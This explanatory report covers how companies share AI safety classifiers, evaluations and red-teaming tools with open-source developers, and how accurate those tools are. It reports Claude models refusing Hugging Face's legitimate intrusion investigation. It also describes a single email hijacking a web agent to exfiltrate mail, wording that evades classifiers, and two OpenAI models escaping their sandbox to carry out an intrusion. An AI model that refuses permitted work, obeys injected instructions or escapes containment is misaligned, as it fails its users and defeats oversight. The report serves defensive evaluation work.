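# Industry funding and sharing of AI safety tools with open-source developers

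## What are AI safety tools, and why do open-source developers need help with them?

AI safety tools are the software, data and models that people use to prevent, detect, measure or report harm from an AI system. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb, a set of test questions about self-harm, and a web form for reporting dangerous answers. Several large technology companies, including Meta, Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI, give away some of their tools, and some also contribute money or staff time to tools that others maintain. The recipients are open-source developers, a loose term for people who publish software or models for others to use, or who build on what others publish.

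A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) places models on a spectrum of openness. At one end are closed models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which customers can query but whose weights and training methods the companies keep private. At the other end are open-source models, whose developers disclose the weights, the training code and information about the training data. Open-weight models lie between the two. Anyone can download, run and modify them, but their developers need not reveal how they trained them. Most models that people call open are of this kind, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Most of the difficulties below arise because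 a model's weights are public, so they apply to open-source models too.

Open-source developers fall into three groups. Some release open-weight models, as Mistral and DeepSeek do. Others, such as a start-up with a tutoring app or a hospital's software department, build products on a model that somebody else trained. The last group maintains ordinary open-source software, such as an encryption library or a web server. These maintainers may never use a language model, and they most need help finding and fixing security faults. The shortage of safety tools for chatbots and agents mainly affects the people who build products, because the public uses models through those products.

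### Five kinds of tool

The most familiar kind of safety tool is the safety classifier, a model such as Meta's Llama Guard that checks whether a message breaks a content policy. A developer uses it to check the user's prompt before it reaches the chatbot and the draft answer before it reaches the user. If either one fails, the application sends a refusal instead. Llama Guard 3 uses thirteen categories of harm, including violent crimes and elections. A list of such categories with their definitions is called a harm taxonomy.

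An evaluation is a repeatable test made of tasks, a procedure and a scoring rule. SimpleSafetyTests, one of the simplest, is a set of handwritten prompts in five areas, including suicide and scams, and a model should refuse all of them. Developers can compare two models by counting how many prompts each one fails to refuse.

Automated testing tools check models for weaknesses. *The State of Open Source AI Trust and Safety*, by Spisak, Greco and colleagues, lists several, including garak, a scanner that tests for many weaknesses at once. It tries jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a document or email that the model then follows), and it checks whether the model leaks data or makes things up.

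Runtime controls operate while the system is in use. With NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, a developer can write a rule that stops a customer-service bot from discussing politics or makes it follow a fixed sequence of questions. Logs are also runtime controls, since nobody can investigate a bad answer without a record of it. One developer interviewed for *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) received a notification of every prompt sent to their model, along with the output.

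Finally, safety tools include channels for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and Gao and colleagues drew 874 cases from it. Vulnerability reports need a private channel, so that someone who finds a phrase that reliably defeats a filter can tell the people able to fix it before the phrase becomes widely known.

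### Safety in the model and safety around it

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. The effects of that training are stored in the model's weights, so they are included whenever the weights are shared, although a determined user can remove them. Filters, logs, account checks and staff who read complaints are part of the system around the model and are not included in the download.

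OpenAI made this distinction when it released its gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025. In the *gpt-oss* model card, it warned that some developers would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its products and its API, the programming interface through which customers use its closed models. It said it wrote a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems.

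*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of AI safety depends on the system around a model. A company that serves a closed model can screen inputs and outputs, identify its customers, watch for misuse, enforce its usage policy and withdraw a bad version. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because existing copies would keep running even if it stopped distributing the model. People download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

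### A small team with an open-weight chatbot

Suppose three people at a tenants' advice charity want a chatbot that answers questions about rent and eviction. They pick an open-weight model so that tenants' messages stay on the charity's server.

Their work starts with choosing a model, and its documentation may not help them much. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes a "safety card" describing which earlier models a model descends from, how its developers aligned it and how it performed in safety tests. Until such cards are common, the team has to piece this information together itself. Next it trains the model further on old advice letters, which carries a risk even if the team means no harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cautions that well-meaning users can get past a model's guardrails by accident, and that current evaluations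 often miss this. So the team needs safety tests, and should repeat them after the extra training.

The team also needs filters. It has to find a classifier that covers its languages, run it on hardware with enough memory, accept the delay it adds to each answer and set its threshold. A filter that is too strict will block a tenant who describes a landlord's threats, while one that is too loose will let abuse through. A customer of a closed model usually has less of this work to do, because most models behind an API already come with input and output filters or a step that rewrites risky prompts, as François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. OpenAI's closed-model customers can use a real-time API with built-in moderation and cut off an answer midway, heise online noted in *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model*.

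| What the chatbot needs | The charity's team | A customer of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Chooses, hosts and adjusts a classifier | Usually gets them with the API |
| Monitoring for misuse | Builds the logs and finds someone to read them | Provider watches traffic; customer may add its own logs |
| Usage rules | Writes and enforces them | Provider enforces a general policy |
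| Repair after a fault | Finds the fault, installs a new version, tests again | Provider patches or withdraws the version |
| Tests for this particular use | Finds or writes them | Has the same job |
| Complaints from users | Sets up a channel and answers | Has the same job, with a provider to pass faults on to |

The last two rows matter because using a closed model saves a customer only part of the work. No provider tests, for example, whether a chatbot gives correct advice on eviction in a particular city.

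The ready-made package also has a drawback, because the customer cannot change its safeguards. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating an intrusion into its infrastructure. It first tried Claude models, which refused much of the work because their guardrails treated analyzing an attack like carrying one out. Hugging Face finished the investigation with a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Brookings uses the case to defend open weights. It is only one case, but it shows why a competent team might want to choose its own safeguards.

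Most teams are less well equipped than Hugging Face. Gao and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build software on pre-trained models and surveyed 86. In the survey, 83% of respondents said a staff shortage was a challenge (50% of all respondents strongly agreed), and 86% reported a gap in knowledge. Fewer (75%) reported problems with money. A lack of benchmarks was a problem for 85%, and the same share reported a lack of monitoring systems. The sample is small and doesn't establish how common these problems are across the industry. One interviewee's team picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe. Collecting users' feedback on safety was the least frequent practice in the survey, and nearly 13% of respondents never did it.

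A second survey, by Spisak and colleagues, found a similar need for tools. It gathered 110 responses at the end of 2024 from members of the AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and nonprofits. Members most wanted better safety evaluations, followed by automated red-teaming (simulated attacks on a model) and better guardrails. About half of the responses came from enterprises, so the need was not limited to small charities. Meta and IBM, which led the group behind the survey, both release such tools.

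### The Columbia Convening

The fullest list of what was missing came from the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics funded and hosted the meeting, and the French government co-sponsored it ahead of its AI Action Summit in February 2025. A working group of twelve spent six weeks on a 40-page background document. More than 45 people then met for a day and worked in five tracks covering harm taxonomies, tools, content classifiers, agents, and public participation. François and colleagues updated the resulting paper in April 2025 and published it that June.

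Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* lists the participants. They included employees of Meta, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face, along with academics, nonprofit researchers and officials, among them an adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. Nobody on the list came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. The hosts had already taken a position in 2023, when they coordinated an open letter, with more than 1,800 signatures, that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. Joseph Spisak of Meta contributed to both the Convening's paper and the AI Alliance survey, so the two sources are not independent. All this is a reason to give the paper's general case for openness somewhat less weight. It matters less for the paper's tables of tools, since anyone can check whether a given filter handles German.

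Those tables show that the field had plenty of tools, but developers had built the same thing several times, often in incompatible forms. Data sets used different harm taxonomies, so anyone who wanted to combine two of them had to relabel the examples, at some expense. These problems most affected users of open models, who had no built-in filters to rely on.

Coverage was thin outside English text. The paper compares twenty filters, counting different sizes of the same model separately. Thirteen handled only English, one accepted images as well as text, and two could give a reason for their decisions. Safety tests that mix text with images or sound were scarce, and most evaluations used single questions rather than realistic conversations. There was no open benchmark for child safety. The existing filters compared files with databases of known abuse images, so they could not detect newly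 generated ones. The law on possessing such material also makes it hard for researchers to share data.

Agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf, had the weakest defences. A content filter examines one message at a time, so it may miss a harmful sequence of steps that each look harmless. François and colleagues give the example of a banking agent that can read balances, save payment templates and schedule transfers. Three transfers of $9,999 at three in the morning might not raise the alarm that a single transfer of $30,000 would. Some products had no protection even against simpler attacks. In March 2025 Sayash Kapoor, a member of the working group, reported that an attacker could use one malicious email to take over Proxy, a web agent from the company Convergence, and have it send them summaries of the user's mail.

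The participants focused on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill. They deliberately excluded expert attackers and most of what happens before a model finishes training. Their list reflects the situation in late 2024 and early 2025, and parts of it are out of date.

The change is easiest to see in filters that developers can adjust. Columbia and Mozilla went on to launch ROOST, which builds open-source safety infrastructure, and in October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers developed with ROOST's help. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the classifier applies it and returns a verdict with its reasoning, which meets two of the Convening's requests. A third request was for a practical "cookbook", which OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* at least partly provides. The charity's team would still have to run the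 classifier on its own hardware, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for cases where speed matters less than the quality of the labels, which is a drawback for a live chatbot. The classifier also reads only text, so it doesn't fill the gap in images and sound.

The AI Alliance has begun to address this duplication through two projects. CUBE is a common format for wrapping benchmarks so that one testing program can run them all, and the Evaluation Reference Stack gathers tools for writing and running evaluations. Whether CUBE saves labour depends on how many benchmark authors adopt it, and a common format would not resolve conflicts between harm taxonomies.

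Companies with closed models made the early progress on safety tools for agents. By April 2025, Anthropic had built a classifier against prompt injection, and OpenAI had given its web agent, Operator, a second model that paused the work when something suspicious appeared on the screen. Both defences protected the companies' own products, so they did little for developers building agents from open components. Even companies with ample money and staff had not solved the problem. Two OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and carried out the intrusion that Hugging Face was investigating in July 2026. Casper and colleagues, writing in 2026, still found little research on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models and listed 16 unsolved technical problems.

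## How do shared safety classifiers work, and how well?

The safety classifiers that companies share are usually language models used only to flag unsafe messages. An application can then block a flagged message or queue it for a person to read.

### From message to decision

*Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the download page for an open-weight classifier that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, includes the code for each step. If the tenants' charity wants to stop its chatbot from encouraging violence against a landlord, its application sends Shieldstral three pieces of text. The first describes the setting and how strict to be, the second turns the policy into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the third is the message itself.

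A language model calculates a probability for every word that could come next. Shieldstral's code takes only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, the score is 0.60 ÷ 0.80, or 0.75. The code flags the message because the score is above the threshold, which Mistral sets at 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, the same message would pass.

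Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes the score as calibrated. In a calibrated system, about three quarters of the messages that score 0.75 break the policy. Calibration can fail when a product's messages differ from the data the maker used, so a team shouldn't assume the scores are accurate. Reviewers can still start with the highest-scoring messages, and testers can measure results at every possible threshold. François and colleagues point out that some closed services don't return probabilities, which rules out some standard measurements.

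OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, returns its reasoning and a verdict. Mozilla.ai, a company founded by Mozilla, offers a ready-made way to run it, and according to the documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the reply ends with either VIOLATION or SAFE. There is no score to adjust, so a developer who wants a stricter filter has to rewrite the policy. The reasoning can help by showing which sentence of the policy caused trouble, but it isn't a reliable record. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't match the developer's policy.

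### Fixed policies and written policies

Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian judge text against categories of harm that their makers chose before training. According to OpenAI, companies usually build such a classifier by having people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe. The classifier learns what the unsafe examples have in common, but it never receives the policy that the labellers followed. The training sets can be fairly small. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that also compares guard models, reports 13,997 examples for the first Llama Guard and 10,500 for ShieldGemma.

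To change the policy of such a classifier, a developer needs new examples and another round of training. A developer who installs it unchanged adopts the maker's definition of harm, which often fits the product poorly. In *Introducing any-guardrail*, Mozilla.ai describes a very common complaint that guard models don't work in a company's own setting, and lists a mismatch between the harm categories and the product as one reason.

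With gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, the developer writes the policy and can edit it at any time. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating, which general harm taxonomies are unlikely to cover. To prepare Shieldstral for policies it had not been trained on, Mistral had a language model rewrite harmless text so that it broke one policy but not a very similar one. Training on these pairs taught Shieldstral to distinguish the two policies. Mistral also converted public data sets with incompatible taxonomies into its question format, which is one way to avoid the relabelling problem that the Columbia Convening described. Shieldstral accepts images as well as text.

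| | Fixed taxonomy (Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian) | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| To change the policy | Collect examples and retrain | Rewrite the question | Rewrite the policy |
| Work per message | Low | Low: one word of output | Higher: writes its reasoning first |
| Explanation | None from Llama Guard or ShieldGemma | None | Written reasoning |
| Size | 1 to 27 billion parameters | 3 billion | 20 or 120 billion |
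| Licence | Each maker sets its own terms | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0, plus OpenAI's usage policy |

Apache 2.0 is a permissive open-source licence that allows commercial use and modification. A free download doesn't always come with such broad rights, so a team that picks a classifier with a fixed taxonomy should read that version's terms.

The smaller models need only modest hardware. Shieldstral runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and so does the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, according to TechInformed. Teams have to run Shieldstral themselves because Mistral offers no hosted version, according to the company's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*.

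The bigger difference is the cost of each check. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that skipping the reasoning cuts the cost per call a hundredfold. The paper promotes a small classifier that outputs only a label, so its authors have a stake in that figure, but OpenAI's experience also suggests that reasoning is expensive. In some recent launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning, which few charities could afford.

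Flexible classifiers can also be less accurate. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies content using a written policy. Training a dedicated classifier may be worthwhile for a large platform with one stable problem, such as spam or threats, but a small team with an unusual policy and no labelled data can't realistically do so.

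### Why most flags can be wrong

Three measures describe a classifier's mistakes. Recall is the share of harmful messages that it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. Recall is calculated only from harmful messages and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones, but precision also depends on how common harmful messages are.

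Take a product that receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, which sounds good. It catches 900 of the harmful messages and misses 100. It also flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 19,980. That makes 20,880 flags in total, and only 900 of them are right:

precision = 900 ÷ 20,880 ≈ 4.3%

So there are about 22 false alarms for every real case, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by almost a thousand to one.

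Accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier judges correctly, does not show this. It is 98% here, but a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also warns against relying on accuracy, because when most cases are harmless, a tool can miss a lot of harm and still look accurate.

At one minute per flag, a product that receives a million messages a month would need two full-time reviewers to check its 20,880 flags, which would take 348 hours. The reviewers might grow careless after hours of false alarms. At the same rates, the charity's chatbot, with 10,000 messages a month, would get about 209 flags, nine of them correct, and one person could check them all in three and a half hours. If the charity has nobody to do that and lets the filter block messages automatically, the filter would block about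 200 harmless messages a month to stop nine harmful ones.

A team can raise the threshold. If this cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 60%, the classifier catches 600 harmful messages and wrongly flags 999 harmless ones. More than a third of its flags are then correct, but it misses 400 harmful messages instead of 100. A team might accept that trade for insults but not for threats of suicide.

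OpenAI uses two stages for subjects such as biology and self-harm. A small, fast classifier with high recall flags messages that might be relevant, and a reasoning model, the internal predecessor of gpt-oss-safeguard, examines only those. In the example above, the second model would have to process 20,880 messages instead of a million. If it kept 90% of the true cases and 5% of the false alarms, 1,809 flags would remain, 810 of them correct. Reviewing them would take 30 hours instead of 348. These rates are illustrative and perhaps optimistic, since the two models may well misjudge the same messages.

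Most published comparisons use F1, which combines precision and recall into a single number (their harmonic mean). F1 depends on the mix of messages too. On a test set in which half the messages are harmful, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of 94%. On the product's real traffic, the same classifier has an F1 of 8%. A developer therefore can't tell from a high F1 how many false alarms to expect. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* recommends reporting recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate, which is much closer to what a team needs to know.

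### Policies the classifier has never met

The main attraction of gpt-oss-safeguard is that it can apply any policy. Researchers at ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and the University of Melbourne tested that claim in *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). Their benchmark has 1,000 conversations on subjects such as privacy, fraud and defamation, each with three policies of increasing difficulty.

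The easiest policy has about 16 rules that don't affect one another. The next has about 29 rules, including exceptions and conditions. In one privacy case, for example, a chatbot's advice is acceptable until the user says the work is for research and asks about including location data. Another rule then requires written consent. The hardest policy has about 33 rules built on invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training. The model has to list exactly the rules that a conversation breaks, which number about six on average.

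| Conversations with every broken rule correctly listed | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

The scoring is harsh because a filter that found five of six broken rules would get no credit, even though it would still have good reason to block the conversation. The 2.0% score means that a developer can't rely on gpt-oss-safeguard to identify which rules a conversation broke when the policy contains exceptions, as most real policies do. It doesn't mean that the model would let almost everything through.

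Checking one rule at a time seems to help. When Zhang and colleagues did this and supplied the parts of the policy relevant to each rule, the score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3% (middle row). The classifier seems to handle single rules much better than a long document. Mistral similarly advises developers using Shieldstral to ask about one policy per question. The drawback is that a policy with 29 rules needs 29 checks for each conversation, and somebody has to work out beforehand which exceptions belong to which rule.

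The benchmark also has weaknesses. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the correct answers, though human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked. ByteDance competes with OpenAI in language models, which could have affected the design, but its own Doubao model scored lower than GPT-5.5.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a common mistake on the simple rules was reacting to a keyword without checking who was speaking. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had quoted or denied as the chatbot's own view. The charity could easily have this problem, since an answer about harassment may have to quote the landlord.

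### Languages other than English

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Korean, Turkish and Canadian French. They took safety rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI, and generated the test messages directly in each language because translation tends to lose local expressions. The messages fall into three groups: plain requests that break a rule, requests that hide the same intent in professional or bureaucratic wording, and chatbot answers close to the boundary of what a rule allows. Each group also includes harmless messages to measure false alarms.

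| Recall / false-positive rate | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 34% / 3% | 3% / 1% | 5% / 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 30% / 4% | 16% / 1% | 3% / 13% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 94% / 27% | 72% / 0% | 44% / 0% |

The gap is very large, but language explains only part of it. Zhao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard the rule that applied to each message, while Llama Guard had only Meta's categories. Some of the rules are about matters such as how companies develop and deploy AI, which a content filter has no reason to cover. The result therefore doesn't mean that Llama Guard 3 catches only 3% of disguised threats in Turkish, though it does show how a classifier with fixed categories performs when tested against a law it wasn't designed for.

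Zhao and colleagues also ran the classifiers on six older multilingual benchmarks, which cover more familiar harms. Average F1 was 60% for Llama Guard 3, 55% for Llama Guard 4 and 71% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. PolyGuard and Nvidia's Nemotron guard, both trained specifically for many languages, reached 77% and 76%. For a team whose users don't write in English, a specialist multilingual classifier may be a better choice than a more famous one.

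The false-positive rate on everyday traffic should be much lower than the 27% in the table, which would mean about 270,000 false alarms per million ordinary messages. The harmless requests behind that 27% are harmful ones with a few words changed, so they are far easier to misclassify than a normal question about rent. *BabelSafe* doesn't measure the rate on everyday traffic.

Zhao and colleagues stood to gain from low scores because the same paper introduced their own classifier, BabelGuard. Its larger version had the highest F1 score in every part of the new benchmark. But they had trained it on data from the same source as the benchmark, so its lead is weak evidence of how well it would do elsewhere. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time, so some of the classifiers' apparent mistakes are debatable.

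Classifiers catch fewer harmful requests when users deliberately try to evade them. Zhao and colleagues added wording to the disguised requests to mislead the classifiers. With this change, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 43% of the requests, down from 72%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 19%. Mistral also warns that obfuscated text can make Shieldstral less reliable. A filter will stop many careless or impulsive users, but it isn't a reliable defense against someone prepared to keep trying.

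There is less outside evidence on the Google and IBM classifiers. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that the largest version of Google's ShieldGemma flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English, 3% in Urdu and none in Igbo. The low English score suggests Google hadn't trained it to treat misinformation as a harm, so this looks like another mismatch of policies, with language making it slightly worse. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested IBM's Granite Guardian on rules drawn from the EU's AI Act. The 3-billion-parameter version averaged 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the 5-billion-parameter version averaged 0.63, so the larger model offered no benefit there.

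### The makers' own figures

In OpenAI's main internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard, the classifier had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, while the reasoning model that OpenAI keeps for its own products scored 52.2%. These scores are in the same range as the 38.6% that Zhang and colleagues measured on separate rules, though the tests differ. OpenAI's figures don't show the sharp drop in accuracy on policies with exceptions.

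OpenAI also published results from a general knowledge exam in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored between 60% in Yoruba and 85% in Spanish. As OpenAI acknowledges, these scores don't measure how well the model detects harmful content. A developer who glanced at the table could easily mistake it for evidence that the classifier works in Yoruba.

Mistral compared Shieldstral with competing models on public data sets. On ToxicChat, a collection of real questions to a chatbot, it reports an F1 of 84.1% for Shieldstral, 79.8% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, 62.4% for ShieldGemma and 51.0% for Llama Guard 4. There are signs that Mistral ran the tests fairly. Its figure for gpt-oss-safeguard is almost identical to OpenAI's own (79.9%), and on a second data set it gave OpenAI's model a higher score than OpenAI had. Mistral also published results in which Shieldstral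 did worse, such as 70.3% against 83.9% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. However, neither *SafePyramid* nor *BabelSafe* includes Shieldstral, so the evidence of its performance so far comes mainly from Mistral's own tests.

Scores also vary with who runs the test. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 43.9% on RTP-LX when Mistral ran it and 57% when Zhao and colleagues did. Differences in prompts, settings or the choice of languages could explain this 13-point gap. The gap is larger than many of those between competing products, so a lead of two or three points in a maker's own table is very little evidence that its product is better.

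Even tests described as independent often have some connection to a company that makes safety classifiers. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reported that IBM's Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on GuardBench. Researchers at the European Commission built that benchmark from 40 data sets, but IBM chose when to publicise the result. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested guard models on three open data sets in partnership with Nvidia, which makes one of the models. It says it carried out the analysis independently and that the field has no common standard for such tests. *BELLS-O* criticises existing benchmarks for favouring vendors and leaving out cost and delay. It measures both, along with detection and false alarms, for 28 systems from 17 providers.

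Teams therefore have to test a classifier on their own messages before relying on it. Mozilla.ai's free any-guardrail software makes this easier by running different classifiers through the same interface. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* used it on a humanitarian chatbot in English and Farsi and checked, among other things, whether a policy written in Farsi led to different decisions from the same policy in English.

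The charity could do something similar in a few days, but it would need two sets of messages. A random sample of 1,000 real messages would give a fair estimate of the false-positive rate. If that rate were 2%, the filter would flag about 20 harmless messages. The same sample might contain only one harmful message, which is far too few to measure recall, so the team would also have to write or collect a few hundred harmful examples in the languages its tenants use.

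## How are safety evaluations and testing tools shared?

The charity's team also needs to evaluate the chatbot itself, because checking a filter reveals little about how the chatbot behind it behaves. The team can build most of this evaluation from free material, since governments, companies and nonprofits give away test questions and the software that runs them.

### One test from start to finish

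Inspect is an open-source framework for running evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The *Inspect* documentation splits an evaluation into three parts. The dataset holds the tasks, usually as a table with one column for prompts and another for the right answers or marking guidance. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model. The scorer checks whether that answer is good enough.

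The first example in Inspect's documentation adapts the Sally-Anne test, which measures whether someone understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one question, a sweater is in a bucket until Hannah moves it to the pantry. The model must say where Hannah will look for it, and the target answer is "pantry". The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer and then has the answer criticised and improved. The scorer calls a language model to compare the result with the target. An exact text match would take less computation, but it would mark "She'd look in the pantry" as wrong. Inspect saves a log of the run, so a person can read the answers afterwards.

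The charity could replace the table with 200 messages from imaginary tenants, including some who ask how to frighten a landlord, and put marking guidance in the second column. It would also need to adjust the scorer's instructions. It could then repeat the test on another model by changing one name in the command.

### Five shared tools

Inspect runs any test a developer gives it. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, provides more than 200 ready-made tests, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect because Inspect offered features that would have taken months to build.

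PyRIT and garak look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it. Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, which automates mock attacks so that security staff and engineers can find risks in their own generative AI systems. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced that the company had also built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its platform for developing AI applications. PyRIT has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, chose PyRIT for a study of tools for attacking agents, partly because it was open source. Nvidia's garak, the scanner described earlier, tries many known weaknesses in one run.

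Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to investigate another. A developer writes a seed instruction describing a situation to explore. An "auditor" model acts out that situation with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception, flattery or help with a harmful request. For the release, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. A model may behave differently if it notices it is in a test, so an add-on to the third version of Petri runs the tested model with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in real use.

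AILuminate is closer to a ready-made test. MLCommons, an association that grew out of a project for measuring computing speed, developed it with the nonprofit AI Verify Foundation. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) describes 12 harm categories with 1,000 official prompts in each. Half the prompts imitate users who ask outright for something harmful. The rest imitate users who know a little about safety training and add a pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons grades the results from Poor to Excellent.

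| Tool | What a developer gets | Terms | Who maintains it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Framework for running any evaluation | MIT licence | AISI, with some extensions from Meridian Labs |
| PyRIT | Automated attacks | MIT licence | Microsoft |
| garak | Scanner for known weaknesses | Open source | Nvidia |
| Petri | Auditor and judge for simulated conversations | Open source | Meridian Labs |
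| AILuminate | Prompts, testing software and grades | Software under Apache 2.0; official prompts secret | MLCommons |

ITmedia still listed garak as Nvidia's and PyRIT as Microsoft's in its report on an Nvidia announcement of 4 August 2026. Petri has moved from Anthropic to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. It is less clear who is responsible for Inspect. The package page for *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released on 26 September, lists the UK AI Security Institute as the author. But Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, is a founder of Meridian Labs, and Anthropic counts Inspect among Meridian's tools.

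The tests also need maintenance. Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit that manages Inspect Evals under contract to AISI, asked for money for three full-time staff in September 2025 and got enough for 1.2. Its appeal for donations describes tests that crashed, had badly configured tools, or began to work differently, without anyone noticing, after other software was updated. Although Arcadia had an incentive to stress such problems, the complaints came from users, including six people at AISI and two at its American counterpart, and some users were rechecking the tests themselves before trusting them.

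### Why two scores may not match

Suppose the charity's chatbot gives a violating answer to 8 of its 200 test messages, which is 4%. Another 200 messages of the same kind might have produced five violations or twelve. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the measured rate, n is the number of messages and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

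With p = 0.04 and n = 200, the interval runs from 2.0% to 7.7%. If a second model fails on 14 of 200 messages (7%), its interval runs from about 4% to 11%, so the difference between the models could easily be due to chance. The team can compare the models more precisely by giving both the same messages and looking at those that only one model failed, or by using more messages. With 12,000 messages, the size of AILuminate's official test, the interval for a 4% failure rate runs from 3.7% to 4.4%.

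A large safety test may include only a few prompts for each model and type of harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 24 basic prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm. The lowest failure rate it reports before any attack is 1.56% for violent crimes, or three answers out of 192. For a single model, one bad answer changes a category's rate by four percentage points, and a model that passes all 24 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 14%. The small number of prompts is one reason MLCommons hasn't published category results for individual models.

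The interval covers only sampling error, but the scorer also makes mistakes. If the chatbot gives 8 bad answers out of 200, and the scorer misses 10% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, it will report about 17 violations. The measured rate will then be 8.4%, when the true rate is 4%. Testing more messages won't fix this, because the scorer's error rates will stay the same.

Scorers in real use can be much worse than that. When Maple and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels, it passed 16.4% of the violating answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The 37.9% rate can't hold across the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least that share of all answers, and it flagged only 18.65% of the answers to jailbreaks. The human-labelled answers were presumably harder to judge than most. So nobody can simply use the published error figures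 to correct the published rates, which Maple and colleagues warn against reading as precise.

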